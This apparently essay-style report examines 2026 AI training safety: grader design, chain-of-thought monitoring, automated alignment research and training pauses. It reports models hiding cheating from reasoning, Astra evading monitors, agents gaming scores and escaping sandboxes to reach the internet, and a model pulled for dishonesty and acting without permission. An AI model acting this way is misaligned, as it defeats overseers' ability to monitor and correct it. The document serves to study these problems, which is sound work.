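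The wording of such a document matters more than one labeller's opinion. InstructGPT learned to hedge too much partly because OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility. A model that consistently applied a badly worded principle hundreds of thousands of times would produce the same kind of systematic error, with even less disagreement to reveal it.

### What OpenAI discloses about its graders

OpenAI's August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes changes to its RL training. For its most capable models, OpenAI is improving reward models so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more kinds of task. It also trains models to be more honest about what they have done, and tries to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders or tools. The post does not explain who labels the examples these reward models learn from, or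 how often the reward models miss unsafe behaviour. OpenAI has published more about its internal code reviewer than about the graders used to train its main models.

A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The paper borrows the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where it means a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

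The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI's accompanying guidelines recommend having AI agents clean up the training tasks, alongside manual review and quality checks, and tuning graders to penalize models that try to exploit the test environment. Cleaning up the tasks is sensible given how many faulty ones OpenAI had found in public benchmarks. It also removes opportunities to cheat before training starts, whereas a penalty works only when the grader detects the attempt.

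These guidelines describe what a safety case should contain, and OpenAI expects them to change. They cover only RL training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. A record of OpenAI's training runs would be stronger evidence of what it does on every run.

### Why graders do not read the model's reasoning

Current models usually write a chain of thought before they answer or act. A grader that read it could catch a model planning to cheat, but OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to hide the chain of thought from automated graders.

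Suppose that a programming task has a faulty test, and that the model can do one of three things: solve the task, exploit the fault after writing down its plan, or exploit the fault without mentioning it. These are the rewards under two kinds of grader:

| What the model does | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 | 1 |
| Exploits the fault and writes down the plan | 0 | 1 |
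| Exploits the fault silently | 1 | 1 |

The first grader penalizes some cheating, but it rewards silent cheating as much as honest work, so a model can raise its score by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. The second grader penalizes no cheating, so the model has no reason to hide its plan. A separate monitor can then find the plan in the reasoning, and the developer can fix the test.

OpenAI has experimental evidence for this effect. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized a model during RL when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalized it too heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

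Hiding the reasoning makes grading less accurate, because a grader given only the result cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess. This was the problem with DeepSeek-R1's multiple-choice questions. OpenAI accepts this loss of accuracy so that the reasoning remains a source of evidence not directly shaped by training.

The separation has already failed by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that graders had seen the chain of thought in a limited part of the RL training behind some released models. According to the announcement, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI fixed the affected reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. This finding is reassuring about those models but does not rule out a small effect.

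Developers can also train against a monitor indirectly. If they discard every model that the monitor flags and keep the others, they select partly for models that the monitor doesn't flag. This pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from grading, because it acts on a few candidate models rather than millions of answers, but repeated selection could still matter.

### Monitoring as an additional layer

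A grader changes the model, while a monitor alerts people or other programs that can then stop a run. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in the same August post, classifiers read the model's internal activations at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

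Using several stages keeps false alarms manageable. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 agent sessions contain an attempt to break out of the test environment. A first stage that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions produces 99 real warnings and 999 false ones, so staff who relied on it alone would receive about ten false alarms for every real one. If a second stage passes on 95% of the real warnings and 2% of the false ones, staff receive about 94 real warnings and 20 false ones.

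OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the activity it covers. The company requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools once a model is at least as capable as Sol, the model before Astra. In August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic, so the resources it needs grow with the computing power used, as they do for RLVR.

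The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, show why OpenAI does not want to rely on written reasoning alone. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions to change their chain of thought. Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, reports that Astra did so in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model with this ability could also leave out of its reasoning what a monitor is looking for.

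Astra sometimes wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning, only instructions to tools. Its reasoning became even less informative when researchers told it to evade monitoring. These tests deliberately provoked the behaviour, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does. But OpenAI's policy of not penalizing reasoning did not prevent the decline.

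In another test, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misbehaviour warnings as Sol. Astra may behave better, the monitor may miss more of its misbehaviour, or both. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the warnings would halve without any improvement in behaviour. Telling these explanations apart would require finding the misbehaviour by some means other than the monitor.

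OpenAI has responded by relying on several safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection meant to work even if one fails. OpenAI says it now measures during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. It relies more on isolation and monitoring while a model is in training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Reading activations may also help, since a model still performs computation when it writes nothing down, though a classifier can only find patterns its developers have trained it to recognize.

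### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has also tested whether models can design the training that corrects other models. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure:

- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief)
- compliance with disguised harmful requests, known as jailbreaks
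- obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU and submit it for scoring. Copies could see each other's results, but not the test questions or the name of a further benchmark held back for checking.

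The score has the same form as the PGR in weak-to-strong experiments, but it starts from the untrained model and uses a perfect score as the ceiling. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents worked to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks, which rewards balanced improvement. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If any benchmark does not improve, the geometric mean is zero.

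The leading method beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark for all ten problems. The team then trained larger models with selected methods. Across the ten problems, these models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, which had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. For deception, the improvement carried over to a model 4.5 times as large. This is evidence that the methods still work after a modest increase in scale.

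Most methods did not need labels from a better model, and the rules forbade copying one. About 74% used answers written by the model being trained, often sorted or filtered by simple rules. For sycophancy, nearly every method trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This is close to Constitutional AI in spirit and fits the idea that training often brings out behaviour a model can already produce.

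The capability check was less strict than the phrase "preserving capability" suggests. It rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a benchmark fell entirely below the original model's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore have made the models less useful, as it did when small models learned from Aligner's corrections.

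#### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the best automated method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

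The comparison favors the agents, as the team says. The agents saw their scores and could try again, while people submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck raised its score somewhat. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. This is less surprising given that a single benchmark that doesn't improve is enough to produce a zero, and the researcher can't see it.

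A fairer test of human judgement compares agents that start from a person's idea with agents that do not. Their results were similar across 30 runs of each kind. People may therefore add little to the choice of a first idea when the benchmarks already exist. But people chose the benchmarks, and so determined what counted as an improvement.

About 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. Some agents tried to imitate a benchmark's format in their training data or to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these entries became a reported result. However, the reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the open-ended audits used as a further test, so errors that Claude models share could have gone undetected at every stage.

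#### A weaker model trains a stronger one

One smaller experiment is closer to commercial practice. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through some supervised training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 according to Epoch AI's index (158 against 156). Sonnet could improve the early version only by creating training data, and the score came from an audit covering all ten problems.

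After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This result goes further than the April 2026 study of weak supervision, whose best method brought no significant improvement on a commercial model. Still, the two models were almost equally capable, and Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on the same audit that measured success. The released model had not been tuned to that audit in the same way, so the 7-point difference may understate its lead. The team did not test whether the improvement would last through long RL training on other tasks, which a commercial model would have to undergo.

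### The training pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, developers delayed or stopped training, or restricted a model's use, because they did not trust their safeguards enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July, describes the first case, in which a model for long-running tasks failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended internal access, then restored limited access after adding new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions.

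Incidents in which AI agents got around the limits of their test environments then led OpenAI to stop training as well. Anthropic's later delay, by its own account, did not follow an incident. The main cases were:

| Company | What it held up | How long | What it wanted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for release | two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
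| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | Smaller runs and tests to provide more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Repairs after agents tried to break out, and no internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | Better protection of the model's weights and better alignment |

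OpenAI ended the September training pause on 1 October. According to its account of the tests, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of agents found software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI said it repaired these flaws before resuming and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

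OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that weak safeguards can delay training, but less clear evidence about labels, because most of the work before resuming concerned isolation, software flaws and monitoring. A developer with perfect graders would still need to do that work while training models. The hold on the largest RL run is more relevant to labels, because OpenAI wanted evidence about the model's behaviour before using the compute.

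GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of supervision failing to keep up. OpenAI trained the model but decided in September not to release it. According to an interview in the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more often dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with RL, so it regards the pretraining as usable and the later training as the part to redo.

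#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay affects direct scaling more directly, because it postpones pretraining. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, by StanislavKrym, quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, by UA.News, reports that smaller research runs continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety-related work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

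Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the run begins. Anthropic alone decides when its standard has been met. The article also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, with the stated purpose of protecting the model's weights from theft. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. But if preventing theft was the main reason, the delay is much weaker evidence that alignment limits scaling.

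Anthropic has also introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The rule gives people some time to examine a model before it is used to help build its successor, although two weeks is short and Anthropic decides which research is exempt.

#### Checks from outside

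Outsiders have begun to test some of these claims. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

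In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can get access to model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' safeguards, and will publish a report on this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.
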